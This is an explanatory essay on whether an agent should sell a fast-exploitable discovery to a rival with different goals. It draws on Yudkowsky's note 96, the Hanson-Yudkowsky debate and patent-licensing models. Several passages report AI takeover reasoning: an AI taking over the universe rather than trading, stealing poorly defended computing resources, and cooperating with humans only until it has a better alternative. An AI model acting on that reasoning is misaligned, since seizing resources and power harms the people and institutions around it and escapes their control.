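# Should an agent sell a quickly exploitable discovery to a rival with different goals?

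## The question and the argument for keeping the discovery

An agent that makes a valuable discovery can use it, sell it, or do some of both. Inventors license patents, firms guard trade secrets, and governments classify research. In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, these are versions of one problem, and an agent is anything that has goals and picks actions to further them, such as a person, a company, a state, or a computer program. The usual reasons for selling may fail when the discoverer could quickly turn its discovery into a lasting advantage and the potential buyer has different goals, because the discoverer must weigh the buyer's money against everything the discovery itself would bring.

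The *holder* is the agent that has made the discovery and must decide what to do with it. The *rival* is another agent, with different goals, that doesn't have the discovery but could use it. *Exclusive use* means exploiting the discovery while nobody else has it.

The argument for exclusive use comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about how fast a machine that can improve its own intelligence would grow, which he treats as a question about investment and return. In section 3.9 he considers whether one such machine would pull far ahead of the others or many would advance together. He imagines a simple trick that gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing from individual atoms) after five seconds. He says the case is too extreme even for him to find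 plausible, but it isolates the effect of a short window. The runner-up will almost certainly not find the same trick before the leader has finished.

In note 96 to that passage, Yudkowsky considers a runner-up who would pay a billion dollars for the discovery within one second. He argues that the holder gets a larger part of the universe, and so a higher total return, "by keeping mum for the five seconds" that full exploitation takes. He concludes that a rational agent has "no convergent instrumental motive to sell" a discovery of this kind to an agent with different goals. A convergent instrumental motive is a reason to do something that agents with almost any final goal would share, because doing it helps them achieve that goal. The standard example is wanting more energy, which helps an agent whether it wants to build cities or pile up paperclips.

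### The premises

Note 96 is one sentence long. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The discovery is powerful enough. Full exploitation brings far more resources than the rival could hand over today.
2. The holder can reinvest the gains quickly. Each gain helps to produce the next, and the whole process ends before anyone else has the discovery.
3. The rival's goals differ from the holder's, so resources in the rival's hands do little or nothing for the holder.
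4. Exclusive use therefore yields the holder more than any price the rival can pay.
5. So there is no convergent instrumental motive to sell.

The argument needs each of its first three lines. A method that adds two percent to crop yields is useful and quick to adopt, but it wouldn't let its holder take over the world, so a billion dollars would be an excellent price for it. If a method would bring enormous power only after thirty years, the rival has thirty years to find, copy or steal it, and a holder who refused the money might end up with neither the money nor the advantage. If the rival wants exactly what the holder wants, the holder loses nothing when the rival succeeds, and may even prefer to hand over the discovery so that two agents are pursuing the same goal.

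Yudkowsky also makes two assumptions that he does not list. The first is that the holder, working alone, will succeed. This is true by stipulation in the five-second case, but a holder with an even chance of failing has something to gain from a partner. The second is that the rival pays in dollars, out of what it already owns. A rival might instead promise a share of what it will win with the discovery, which could be worth vastly more than a billion dollars if the holder could make the rival keep its word. Two notes later Yudkowsky suggests that computer-based minds might coordinate well by knowing each other's source code, which could make such a deal possible, but he does not apply this idea to the sale.

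### What the conclusion leaves open

Yudkowsky concludes in note 96 that selling the discovery is not instrumentally convergent, which is a much weaker claim than that every agent must always refuse to sell. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on an explanatory website about AI alignment, gives a semi-formal account of the term. Take a large collection of possible goals. For each goal *k*, let *U_k* measure how well an outcome satisfies it, and let the agent pick the policy with the highest expected *U_k*. An action X is instrumentally convergent if the best policy involves X for the great majority of the goals. The article proposes a cut-off of 90 percent, an admittedly arbitrary figure.

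Selling the discovery could still be useful. In Arbital's example, a traveller who wants to be in San Francisco does better to buy a $20,000 plane ticket than to stay at home, but buying it is a poor plan when someone else sells a ticket for $400. Similarly, a billion dollars would help the holder with almost any goal, and the offer is poor only compared with what the holder could do in the next five seconds. The article applies the same test to trade. A machine that wants paperclips may get more of them by trading with humans under property law than by doing nothing, but respect for property is not convergent if the machine could get 10^55 paperclips by ignoring property law.

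A claim about most goals allows for agents with unusual ones, and Yudkowsky himself remarks that for any given deed, some possible minds will decline to do it. An agent would not be making a mistake by selling if it cared about the rival's welfare, valued openness for its own sake, or had promised to share and cared about keeping promises.

Strictly read, the conclusion is not advice to refuse, because "most goals give no reason to sell" is a weaker claim than "most goals give a reason not to sell". Yudkowsky's stated ground does support the stronger claim in the five-second case, since an agent with nearly any use for resources does better with a larger part of the universe. As the window lengthens or the prize shrinks, the stronger claim loses support first, and in a range of cases the answer will depend on the particular holder's goals and circumstances. None of this bears on whether keeping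 the discovery is good for anyone else, since a strategy that serves nearly every goal its holder might have can still be a disaster for bystanders.

### Hanson's question

The background to the note is a November 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their slang for very rapid self-improvement). One post, *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is a dialogue in which a Believer and a Skeptic discuss what the newly evolved human brain might achieve. The Skeptic expects humans to trade ideas with chimpanzees, and cites David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, the result that two parties can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything. The Believer replies that nothing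 a chimpanzee could give back would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

Hanson replied in the comments that the species boundary did stop useful genes from passing to chimpanzees, but that innovations among humans have spread by imitation and communication as well as by conquest. This spread, he wrote, has limited how far the first to have an innovation could get ahead, and he asked what barrier would end that pattern. Later in the thread, he imagined a society like the present one with one or more AIs added. He asked what would keep one AI's discoveries from reaching the others before long, and why an AI that did not care about humans should use its discoveries to fight when it could use them to trade.

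Hanson was asking about two things, leakage and trade. The short window in the 2013 case addresses leakage, and note 96 addresses trade. Yudkowsky had already sketched the answer on trade within days of the question. On 29 November 2008, under a post by Hanson, he described the choice facing an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for humans. It could share its technology and trade, gaining 10 "utilons" (units of whatever the AI values), or take over the universe, gaining 1,000. He expected it to take over.

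The numbers are not evidence, and he did not offer them as measurements. They restate the premise that the discovery is powerful enough. Hanson's post had attacked that premise, arguing that people can frame any large technology as a total war. If each side believes that the other seeks complete victory and that every gain for one is a loss for the other, both will hoard what they know, and the belief will become true. Hanson argued that most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom do much harm to losers. Anyone who claims that a particular technology is different needs to give a reason that would not apply equally to every other large technology.

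Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, nobody runs away with the lead, even if nobody shares. On moderately steep ground, the leader dominates only if the participants keep their advances to themselves. Where there are cliffs, a participant who has been trading openly can make one more discovery and then have the option of taking over. He held that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy can operate only on moderately steep ground, where he placed nanotechnology. He placed AI among the cliffs. So the two men disagree less about what the holder of such a discovery should do than about whether cliffs exist. In a later restatement of his view, quoted in the blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says that innovations "are typically tiny compared to the world economy". He has also said that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change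 his view of intelligence, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

### The novelist's case

Section 3.9 also contains the opposite picture. Yudkowsky asks why, if knowledge breeds more knowledge, the country that knows most isn't pulling away from the rest. His figures have China growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent, because China can easily import what others have already worked out. Hominids did pull away from chimpanzees, since their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether a lead compounds therefore depends heavily on whether the improvements spread to rivals.

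From this he builds two extreme scenarios. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their designs differ so much that one AI can hardly use another's improvements. The leader may be only seven days ahead when its growth takes off, but its lead then becomes very large. In the global one, many AIs are similar enough to exchange improvements freely. Each gains very little from using an innovation itself compared with what it can earn by selling it to all the others, so few innovations stay secret. Yudkowsky compares this to Stephen King, who sells a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers rather than keeping it to himself, and buys more books with the proceeds.

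King doesn't need to share his readers' goals to sell them novels. Almost all ordinary commerce is between agents with different goals, so the difference in the third premise prevents a sale only in combination with the other premises, when the buyer could use the thing sold to compete for something the seller wants. A copy of a novel doesn't help a reader take King's property. King also gives up very little by selling, because an unpublished novel brings its author almost nothing. And he has many buyers whose payments add up, while note 96 describes one rival making one offer.

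Yudkowsky leans towards the local scenario, mainly because he expects the returns on improved intelligence to be large enough to outweigh the other variables. Still, Hanson's argument and the example of open-source chess programs, which progressed faster because their authors shared improvements, led him to regard the global scenario as "not completely unthinkable". He also warns that the two scenarios differ in many ways that need not go together. A world could have many similar AIs, an active market in small improvements, and occasionally a discovery that its holder would be foolish to sell.

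### Four things a holder can do

Much of the confusion about the argument comes from the word "trade". The holder can keep the discovery and exploit it alone, or it can sell the discovery itself, in which case the rival learns to do the same. Unlike someone who sells a house, the holder still has the discovery after the sale, but gives up exclusive use.

The holder can also keep the discovery secret and sell only what it produces. A hedge fund with a secret trading method takes in clients' money and shares the profits without explaining the method. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. In the version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, UberTool may sell some minor patents along the way but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Note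 96 contains no argument against trading in this way while keeping the discovery. When exploitation takes years, selling products may be how the holder exploits the discovery, provided that customers cannot work out the secret from the products.

Finally, the holder can give the discovery away. Yudkowsky considered this too, in a scenario of 27 November 2008 in which one team produces working emulations of human brains a day before its competitors. The team could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would then have to trust that no competitor was holding back a trick of its own, such as a way to run emulations ten times faster. A gift brings no payment, so the holder needs another motive, such as shared values or the hope of easing a dangerous race.

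The 2008 table of payoffs combines sharing technology and trading goods in a single row, "Share Tech, Trade". Neither that row nor the table's only other row covers a holder that trades goods but keeps its technology to itself. Hanson's question about trading instead of making war could also refer to either kind of exchange. Showing that the holder shouldn't sell the discovery therefore doesn't settle whether it should sell what the discovery produces.

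### The terms of the problem

In game theory, a *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, judged by the agent's own preferences. If a child likes apples twice as much as pears, an apple can have a payoff of 2 and a pear a payoff of 1. Payoffs need not match amounts of money. For example, a billion dollars has a small payoff for an agent that is about to own everything the money could buy.

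In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they do, so one player can gain only at another's expense. For example, two people are playing a constant-sum game if they are dividing ten coins and each wants as many as possible. When the total is zero, the game is called zero-sum. Hanson blamed total wars on the belief that one is in a zero-sum game.

Most sales, by contrast, benefit both sides. Suppose a bicycle is worth 50 to its owner and 80 to a neighbour. If the owner sells it to the neighbour, their total payoff rises by 30, which is the *joint gain*. The price only determines how they divide this gain. At a price of 60, the owner gains 10 and the neighbour gains 20.

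The *disagreement payoff* is what a party gets if the parties don't reach a deal. If a shop has already offered the owner 70 for the bicycle, the owner's disagreement payoff is 70, so the neighbour has to offer more than that, and the joint gain from dealing with the neighbour falls to 10.

A *binding agreement* is one that neither party can break, even when breaking it would be profitable. Suppose two farmers agree to harvest one's farm together this week and the other's next week. Once the first harvest is in, its owner would rather stay at home. The agreement is binding if a court would make him pay for staying at home, but not if he has only given his word.

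In the five-second case, the holder's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without a sale, is close to the entire prize. Suppose the prize is 100 units of resources and a sale would leave each agent with 50. The sale then shifts 50 units from the holder to the rival. If each agent cares only about its own share, the joint gain is zero, so no price can leave both better off, however rich the rival is.

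That result depends on the total staying at 100. If two agents are more likely to succeed than one, or would waste less by cooperating than by fighting, there is a joint gain that a bargain could in principle divide. The holder would then have to consider what could hold the rival to the agreement, since the rival may soon be stronger than any court once it has the discovery.

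## What exclusive use is worth compared with the best price

In the five-second case, the holder is certain to get nearly everything by keeping quiet, so it has no reason to accept any offer. Most discoveries are less reliable. The holder may fail to exploit what it has found, and a second agent may succeed where it fails. The holder must then choose between a smaller chance of success with all the gains and a larger chance with shared gains.

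The choice depends on four quantities. The *prize*, V, is the total resources someone gains control of by fully exploiting the discovery. The rival's *present wealth*, W, is what it can hand over before anyone has exploited the discovery. The *solo success chance*, q, is the probability that the holder, working alone, fully exploits the discovery. The *shared success chance*, r, is the probability that at least one of the two succeeds if both have the discovery.

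Let V be 1,000,000, W be 1, q be 0.7 and r be 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) Assume that each agent cares only about its own resources, that each expects half of the proceeds if both have the discovery, and that failure brings nothing. If the holder keeps the discovery, it expects qV, or 700,000. If it sells for everything the rival owns, it expects rV/2 + W, or 450,001. A cash sale pays only if

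rV/2 + W > qV,

and here it falls short by almost 250,000. So the holder keeps the discovery, even though selling would raise the chance that somebody succeeds from 70 to 90 percent.

The same condition defines how powerful a discovery must be to count as "powerful enough". Dividing by V shows that the sale pays only if W/V is greater than q − r/2, which is 0.25 in this example. The holder therefore refuses whenever the prize is more than four times the rival's wealth. The holder would refuse a rival's offer of a billion dollars for any prize above four billion, so the argument applies even to discoveries that wouldn't win the universe, provided the holder has good prospects alone. If q were 0.4, the holder would expect 400,000 alone and 450,000 after sharing, so giving the discovery away would be better than keeping it.

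### No joint gain, or no money

In this example, the discovery is worth 450,000 to the rival, ignoring any chance that the rival finds it independently. The holder would accept anything above 250,000. Any price between those two figures leaves both better off, with a joint gain of (r − q)V, or 200,000. The only obstacle is that the rival has just 1, so it can't pay a price the holder would accept.

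If the two could make a binding agreement to share the proceeds, the rival's lack of money wouldn't matter. Suppose the holder hands over the discovery in return for 85 percent of whatever either of them wins. The holder then expects 765,000 instead of 700,000, and the rival expects 135,000 instead of nothing. A deal of this kind exists whenever r exceeds q. But a rival that has just won a million may refuse to hand over 850,000, and perhaps nobody will be able to force it to.

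When r is no greater than q, no form of payment helps. Suppose the two would get in each other's way, and r is only 0.6. The holder now needs at least 400,000 to cover its loss, while the discovery is worth only 300,000 to the rival. Even a rival with ten million couldn't make an offer that suits both. So "no price is high enough" can mean that the exchange would produce no gain to divide, or that it would produce a large gain but the buyer can't pay in advance. Yudkowsky's billion-dollar buyer could be in either position.

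Whether r exceeds q depends on how the two attempts relate. If they are independent and each has a 70 percent chance of success, both fail 9 percent of the time, so r is 0.91. If both depend on the same unknown fact, the second attempt adds nothing and r stays at 0.7. If the two would sabotage each other, or destroy much of the result by fighting over it, sharing may be worse than not sharing.

### Licensing to a competitor

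Economists have studied a less severe version of this problem for decades. A firm can license its patented technology to a competitor, but the competitor will then take some of its customers. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999; journal version 2003) describes two effects of such a licence. The *revenue effect* is the licence income, and the *rent dissipation effect* is the profit the licensor loses because it has one more competitor.

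Suppose the firms sell identical goods, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls steadily as total output rises. In convenient units, a monopolist earns 900, while each firm earns 400 if there are two, 225 if there are three, and 144 if there are four. A monopolist that licenses one competitor and collects all of the competitor's profit gets 800, less than the 900 it earned alone. In Arora and Fosfuri's model, a monopolist patent holder never licenses.

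Now suppose two firms already have their own technologies and each earns 400. If one of them licenses an outsider, three firms share the market, and the licensor earns 450 from its own sales and the licence. The extra competition cuts the other established firm's profit to 225, but the licensor doesn't bear that loss. If the second firm also licenses its technology, it earns 288 instead of 225. Both firms then earn 288, less than the 400 each would have earned if neither had licensed.

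This helps to explain why licensing to competitors is common in some industries. Union Carbide licensed its process for making polyethylene widely, and critics complained that the licensing was lowering profits for the whole industry, including Union Carbide. Texas Instruments earned over $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its net income in those years. Arora and Fosfuri also found that chemical firms license more where products are nearly identical, as in petrochemicals, than where they differ, as in pharmaceuticals. A licensee making a standard product takes business from every producer, not mostly from its licensor as it would with a distinctive product.

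The model supports Yudkowsky's conclusion because the holder in his case is a monopolist. It also suggests that the conclusion could fail once two agents have the discovery, since neither has exclusive use to lose and each may gain by selling to a third before the other does.

The size of the discovery also matters. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, analysed two competing producers who can license for a fixed fee. They concluded that major innovations will not be licensed, while equally efficient firms will tend to license minor ones. For example, suppose two firms each produce at a cost of 100 per unit, and no customer will pay more than 160. An improvement cuts the cost to 94. If only the inventor uses it, the two firms earn profits of 576 and 324, or 900 together. If both use it, they earn 484 each, or 968 together, and a licence fee can divide the gain of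 68. If the improvement instead cuts the cost to 52, the inventor earns 2,704 by using it alone and its competitor earns 16, or 2,720 together. If both use it, they earn 1,296 each, or 2,592 together. Sharing the larger improvement lowers their joint profit by 128, so the competitor could not pay enough to make the inventor better off licensing it than nearly driving the competitor out.

A firm may still license its technology to a potential rival to weaken the rival's incentive to invent something better, as in the model in Gallini's (1984) *Deterrence by market sharing*. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, also count avoided research spending among the gains from licensing. In the million-unit example, suppose the excluded rival has some chance of inventing a superior method that would leave the holder with nothing, and that it would stop trying if it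 had the discovery. Sharing becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 36 percent. But this only holds if the rival would stop, and learning the holder's methods may instead make it better at improving on them.

### Unfinished discoveries

Many firms license knowledge long before it yields a product. *Licensing interim R&D knowledge* (Spiegel, 2008) cites a study of more than 240 American biotechnology contracts, over half of which were signed before there was any prototype or clinical test result. Spiegel's model explains why a firm might share unfinished work but refuse to share the finished result.

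Three firms are trying to develop the same technology. Each has its own chance of success, and the leader knows everything the other two know. A licence raises the licensee's chance to the leader's level. If exactly one firm succeeds, it becomes a monopolist. If two or more succeed, they undercut each other's prices until none makes a profit. A finished technology is therefore not worth sharing, but an unfinished one may be, because the licensee might succeed when the leader fails.

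Spiegel finds that the leader licenses both competitors if its own chance of success is below one third. Between one third and a higher threshold, which is always above one half, it licenses only the second-placed firm. Above that threshold, it keeps its knowledge. If the monopoly profit is 100, and the second firm has a 30 percent chance of success and the third has none, then a leader with a 50 percent chance expects 35 by keeping its knowledge. If it licenses the second firm, it expects 25 from the market and can charge a fee of 17.5, for a total of 42.5. A leader with a 70 percent chance expects 49 by keeping its knowledge and only 39.3 by licensing.

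In the 50 percent case, the chance that exactly one firm succeeds is 50 percent both before and after the licence, so the licence creates no joint gain. The leader's extra 7.5 comes entirely from the second firm, which pays because the leader would otherwise license the third firm exclusively. Spiegel shows that this threat can be profitable. If the leader can choose how much knowledge to transfer and is close enough to success, it will sell both competitors "vacuous" licences, which give them almost no knowledge, and each will pay to keep the leader from helping the other.

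With only one rival, the leader cannot make buyers compete for a licence. If Spiegel's assumptions are applied to two firms, a licence raises their joint profit only when the leader's chance of success is below one half. This is stricter than the condition in the million-unit example, where sharing produced a joint gain at q = 0.7, because when both succeed in the example they still have the whole prize to divide, whereas in Spiegel's market they destroy it. Two agents who expect to fight over a discovery are closer to Spiegel's firms, so they have less reason to trade.

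The leader may also sell its knowledge and withdraw from the contest. This is most attractive when success is nearly certain, because the buyer will then probably be alone in the market. But the buyer would have to pay nearly the full value of the prize, so only someone already rich can afford the deal.

### When a large reward favours concealment

In the million-unit example, a binding agreement to share the proceeds would have made the exchange possible. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) describes a situation in which the holder may prefer to say nothing, even though sharing always raises the total payoff and the holder can demand the highest price the rival would accept.

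Two firms race to develop a product, such as a vaccine, and the winner receives a fixed reward. Each can work on the product with a slow existing technology or search for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology may patent it and offer a licence, or use it secretly. Offering a licence reveals to the rival that it is behind. A rival that doesn't know this may keep searching for a technology that the holder already has. Once it knows, it can stop searching and put all its effort into the old technology. This raises its disagreement payoff and lowers the most it will pay for a licence.

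The other factor is the *prior-use defence*, which can allow a firm that independently developed a technology to keep using it after somebody else patents it. If the defence is strong, a patent gives less protection against a rival that already has the technology, so secrecy becomes relatively more attractive. In the cases Kim and Poggi examine for this result, an equilibrium in which both firms conceal their discoveries exists if and only if the defence and the reward are both above certain thresholds. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

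A larger reward can lead the holder to keep its technology secret, even though it also makes a licence more valuable. Suppose the old technology takes four years on average to yield the product, the new one takes two years to find and one more to yield the product, and each firm spends 4 a year. With a reward of 20, Kim and Poggi's formula gives a licence fee of 7.2, which is 90 percent of what each firm expects to make after licensing, before any fee. With a reward of 1,000, the fee is about 301, or 60 percent. The percentage falls because part of the fee comes from research costs that the licence saves, and those costs don't grow with the reward. If the prior-use defence always succeeds, and the rival would go on searching until it found and patented the technology, the holder applies for a patent only when the fee is more than two thirds of each firm's expected profit before the fee. So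 it licenses when the reward is 20 and keeps the technology secret when the reward is 1,000. If the defence never succeeds, it licenses in both cases.

A larger prize therefore counts against a sale, even when the buyer can pay. This result depends on the rival wasting its time. If the rival's best plan is to search for the new technology whatever the holder has found, the holder gains nothing by staying silent, and the two can share.

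### A trader with private information

A trader who learns that a share is underpriced can buy it quietly or sell the information. The arithmetic is the same as for the monopolist above. Suppose the trader expects the share to be worth 60 more than its price, and every unit anyone buys raises the price by 1. Alone, the trader buys 30 units and makes 30 on each, for a profit of 900. If a second trader has the same information, each buys 20 units and makes 20 on each, for a profit of 400. The second trader would therefore pay at most 400 for the information, so the first would make at most 800 by selling it and does better to keep it.

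This changes if the traders dislike risk. The information may be wrong, and a trader who has bought a lot of the share will lose heavily if it is. Suppose each trader accounts for this risk by subtracting the square of the number of units he holds from his expected profit. Alone, the first trader now buys only 15 units, makes 675, and subtracts 225 for the risk, leaving 450. Two traders buy 12 units each and are left with 288 each after subtracting for risk, or 576 together. The information is now worth selling because a second trader can carry some of the risk. A third trader would raise the total to 600, but a fourth would reduce it, so the first trader does best by selling to two others.

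Risk aversion doesn't always favour a sale, however. Suppose the prize is again a million, and a cautious holder values a chance of winning a sum at that sum times the square of the probability, so a 70 percent chance is worth only 49 percent of the sum. Exclusive use is then worth 490,000 to this holder. If the two agents share the discovery and split whatever either wins, the holder has a 90 percent chance of 500,000, worth 405,000. The gap is 85,000, compared with 250,000 for a holder who is indifferent to risk. But if the winner takes everything and each is equally likely to win, the holder has a 45 percent chance of a million, worth only 202,500. Sharing the discovery spreads the risk only if the agents also share the proceeds, which again requires an agreement that both will keep.

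### When selling wins

The case for selling is clearest when the holder has many customers who don't compete with it. A buyer in another country or line of business doesn't reduce the value of the seller's own use of the discovery, so any payment above the cost of the transaction is a gain. But if every buyer could pursue the same million-unit prize and had 1 unit to spend, the holder would need around 700,000 buyers before their payments made up for the loss of exclusive use.

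Selling is also better when the holder lacks something that exploitation requires, such as a factory, a sales force or permission to run clinical trials. In the example, lacking a factory might reduce q to 0.2, while a partnership with a factory owner keeps r at 0.9. If the partners split the proceeds equally, the holder expects 450,000 from the partnership and 200,000 without it. Spiegel reaches a similar result for small firms whose knowledge is worth more to large competitors than to themselves. When the gap is wide enough, the leader always licenses somebody. Universities are an extreme case, since they rarely make products. Jensen and Thursby, in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed American universities and found that most of the inventions the universities license are embryonic and need the inventor's help to become products.

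The holder needs access to the factory, though, and may be able to pay for that without explaining the discovery. The case for selling the discovery itself is strongest when the factory's owner can't do the work without understanding it.

A modest prize makes selling easier too, since the buyer can afford the price and the seller loses less by having a competitor. The seller may still lose market share later. *I never promised you a rose garden* found that companies licensing out valuable technologies tended to have slower growth in market share, and that they demanded stronger payment clauses to compensate. This is a correlation, and firms that already expect to lose share may be the most willing to license. But it fits the idea that the price has to cover the damage from a new competitor.

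### Comparative advantage and seizure

The theory of comparative advantage seems to offer a more general reason to trade. Suppose the holder can make 10 programs or 10 chips in a day, while the rival can make 1 program or 4 chips. The holder is better at both, but it gives up only one chip for each program it makes, while the rival gives up four. If they trade one program for two chips, the rival can spend its day making 4 chips and exchange them for 2 programs, twice as many as it could have made itself. The holder gets 4 chips for work that would have produced 2, so it gains 2 chips a day.

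Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) describes two versions of this argument from debates about whether an advanced AI would operate independently. J. Storrs Hall argued that while an AI improves itself, the rest of the economy is improving too, so the AI should concentrate on what it does best and buy everything else. Magnus Vinding added that most of the knowledge that keeps an economy running has never been written down, so anyone who wants to use it must work with the people and institutions that have it.

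But the law of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, and assumes that each side keeps what it owns. The holder could instead take the rival's workshop. It would then have all 4 chips a day, or 10 if it could run the workshop as productively as its own, instead of the 2 it gains from trade. Trade is better only if the losses from seizing and holding the workshop are equivalent to more than 2 chips a day, or more than 8 in the second case. These include losses from the fighting, the damage, the know-how that leaves with the former owner, and the reaction of everyone else. Ricardo's theorem is correct, but it doesn't measure those losses.

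Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that an AI might find it worthwhile to steal poorly defended computing resources, depending on its preferences, its abilities and the society around it. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, which includes a similar point. If a resource is worth much more than the effort needed to grab and defend it, the first to grab it gains a further advantage. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with all the factors on the list. Both therefore accept that seizing resources can be worthwhile, but they disagree about how often a single agent will find it so easy.

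The loss can also change over time. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy argues that an AI might cooperate with humanity at first, but only until it has prepared a better alternative. Sotala doubts that unwritten knowledge would protect people for long, because it is largely pattern recognition, which machines were already learning to do well. He suggests that AIs might trade with humans at first and later trade only with one another. To a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person, an hour of human work would feel like about six weeks, so it would probably rather hire another fast mind.

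### Working alone or buying from others

Keeping a discovery secret can leave the holder worse off if it also has to do without other people's discoveries. Hanson used UberTool, his imaginary firm of secretive toolmakers, to ask when a small group could get ahead of everyone else by working alone. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

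Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a small group's q will often be far below r, and the group will do better by opening up its work. Engelbart's case is an imperfect test of secrecy, though, because he showed his inventions publicly and never claimed that his team could take over the world. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart failed because better tools did not make his team much faster at producing the next ones, whereas an AI that improved its own intelligence would also get better at making further improvements.

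Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, turns this disagreement into a question about how to divide effort. He points out that self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is the fastest way to progress, and an AI that trades might progress faster. In his model, an AI's intelligence depends on its software S and its hardware H, and it grows most quickly by increasing

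S^α × H^β,

where α and β measure how much each input contributes. The AI can spend effort on improving its own software or on earning money to buy hardware. Hoffman calls the share of effort that goes to software A.

The best plan keeps the two inputs in balance, so that a little more effort would help equally in either place. To preserve that balance as both inputs grow, the AI must divide its effort in proportion to their contributions, which gives

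A = α/(α + β).

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI spends half its effort on its own code and half working for others to pay for hardware. If software matters three times as much, it spends three quarters of its effort on its code. Cheaper hardware or higher wages don't change this split, because the AI gets more hardware for the same effort.

Even a rapidly self-improving agent might therefore spend much of its time trading. But Hoffman assumes that hardware is for sale and software is not, so his AI can't sell a discovery or buy someone else's. His formula gives the amount that a holder should trade in other things while keeping its discovery secret. If projects instead share their software advances or license them for a fee, he expects that anyone could put together a leading AI whenever it was profitable, and that a single winner would be unlikely.

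## How fast exploitation must be for keeping to pay

Even a holder that is sure of succeeding can lose exclusive use of the discovery before it finishes, because the rival may find, copy or steal the discovery. The *exploitation time*, T, is the time from discovery to full exploitation. The *rediscovery rate*, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the rival gets the discovery without buying it. At a rate of one per month, the rival takes a month on average to get it.

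Exploitation is fast if λT is small, meaning that T is short compared with the time the rival needs. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, date the end of China's silk monopoly to 552 AD, when two monks smuggled silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire. While a secret is as safe as China's was before then, a producer can spend twenty years exploiting it and still be fast, whereas a trader who needs an hour is slow if competitors will spot the same opportunity within minutes.

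### A rule for when to sell

Suppose the holder is certain to succeed, and that rediscovery reduces it to an equal contest in which it expects half the prize. If the rediscovery rate is constant, the chance that the rival still lacks the discovery at time T is e^(-λT). The holder then gets all of V, and otherwise it expects V/2, so keeping the discovery yields

(V/2)(1 + e^(-λT)).

Selling starts the equal contest at once and brings in the rival's present wealth, for a total of V/2 + W. Selling therefore pays only if

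T > (1/λ) ln(V/2W).

In the running example, V is 1,000,000 and W is 1. At a rediscovery rate of one per month, the threshold is about 13 months, by which time the holder has only one chance in 500,000 of still being alone. The threshold is this long because a holder that loses its exclusivity ends up in the same equal contest that it would have entered by selling. It therefore risks only the price, 1 unit, for a small chance of winning an extra 500,000.

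A richer rival lowers the threshold. The holder should sell if exploitation would take more than about six months when the rival can pay 1,000, or more than seven weeks when it can pay 100,000. The threshold also applies to the time remaining. If the holder refuses an offer today and the rival still hasn't made the discovery next month, the holder will have even less reason to accept the same offer then, because the work will be closer to completion.

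In Yudkowsky's five-second case, the agent will almost certainly keep its exclusivity. Even if the rival would take only a week on average to find the trick, its chance of finding it within those five seconds is less than 0.001 percent.

### When rediscovery is worse than a sale

The 13-month threshold depends on rediscovery leaving the holder with exactly half, the same share it would have had after a sale. A slightly different share would change the threshold a great deal.

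| Holder's share of the prize after rediscovery | Selling pays if exploitation takes longer than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 months |
| 40% | 1.8 months |
| 49% | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 13.1 months |
| 51% | never pays |

At 49 percent, a holder whose rival makes the same discovery ends up 10,000 units worse off than in an equal contest, far more than the 1 unit it gave up by refusing to sell. At 51 percent, the holder does better if the rival rediscovers it than if it sells at that price, so it should never sell.

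The holder will often keep more than half, because it has already done part of the work when the rival starts. But the law can leave it worse off than a sale would. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) points out that in the United States a firm that rediscovered a secret invention and obtained a valid patent could stop the original inventor from using it. A holder facing that risk is close to the top row of the table, and should consider selling if exploitation will take more than about three weeks.

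### A rival that knows there is something to find

The rediscovery rate can jump if the rival learns that a discovery exists. If the rate rises from one to four per month, the threshold in the running example falls from 13 months to just over three months.

Knowing that somebody has succeeded can also keep the rival searching when it would otherwise have given up. In Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus's model, a firm doesn't know whether the breakthrough it is looking for is possible. It grows more pessimistic the longer it searches without success, and stops once searching no longer seems worthwhile. Suppose a rival that reasons this way starts out thinking there is an even chance that the discovery exists, would take a month on average to find it if so, and gives up when its confidence drops to 30 percent. It will give up after about 26 days. By then it has had a 57 percent chance of finding the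 discovery, which leaves a 43 percent chance that the holder stays alone however long exploitation takes. For a price of 1, the holder should never sell to such a rival. But if the rival hears that somebody has succeeded, it has no reason to give up, and the 13-month threshold applies again.

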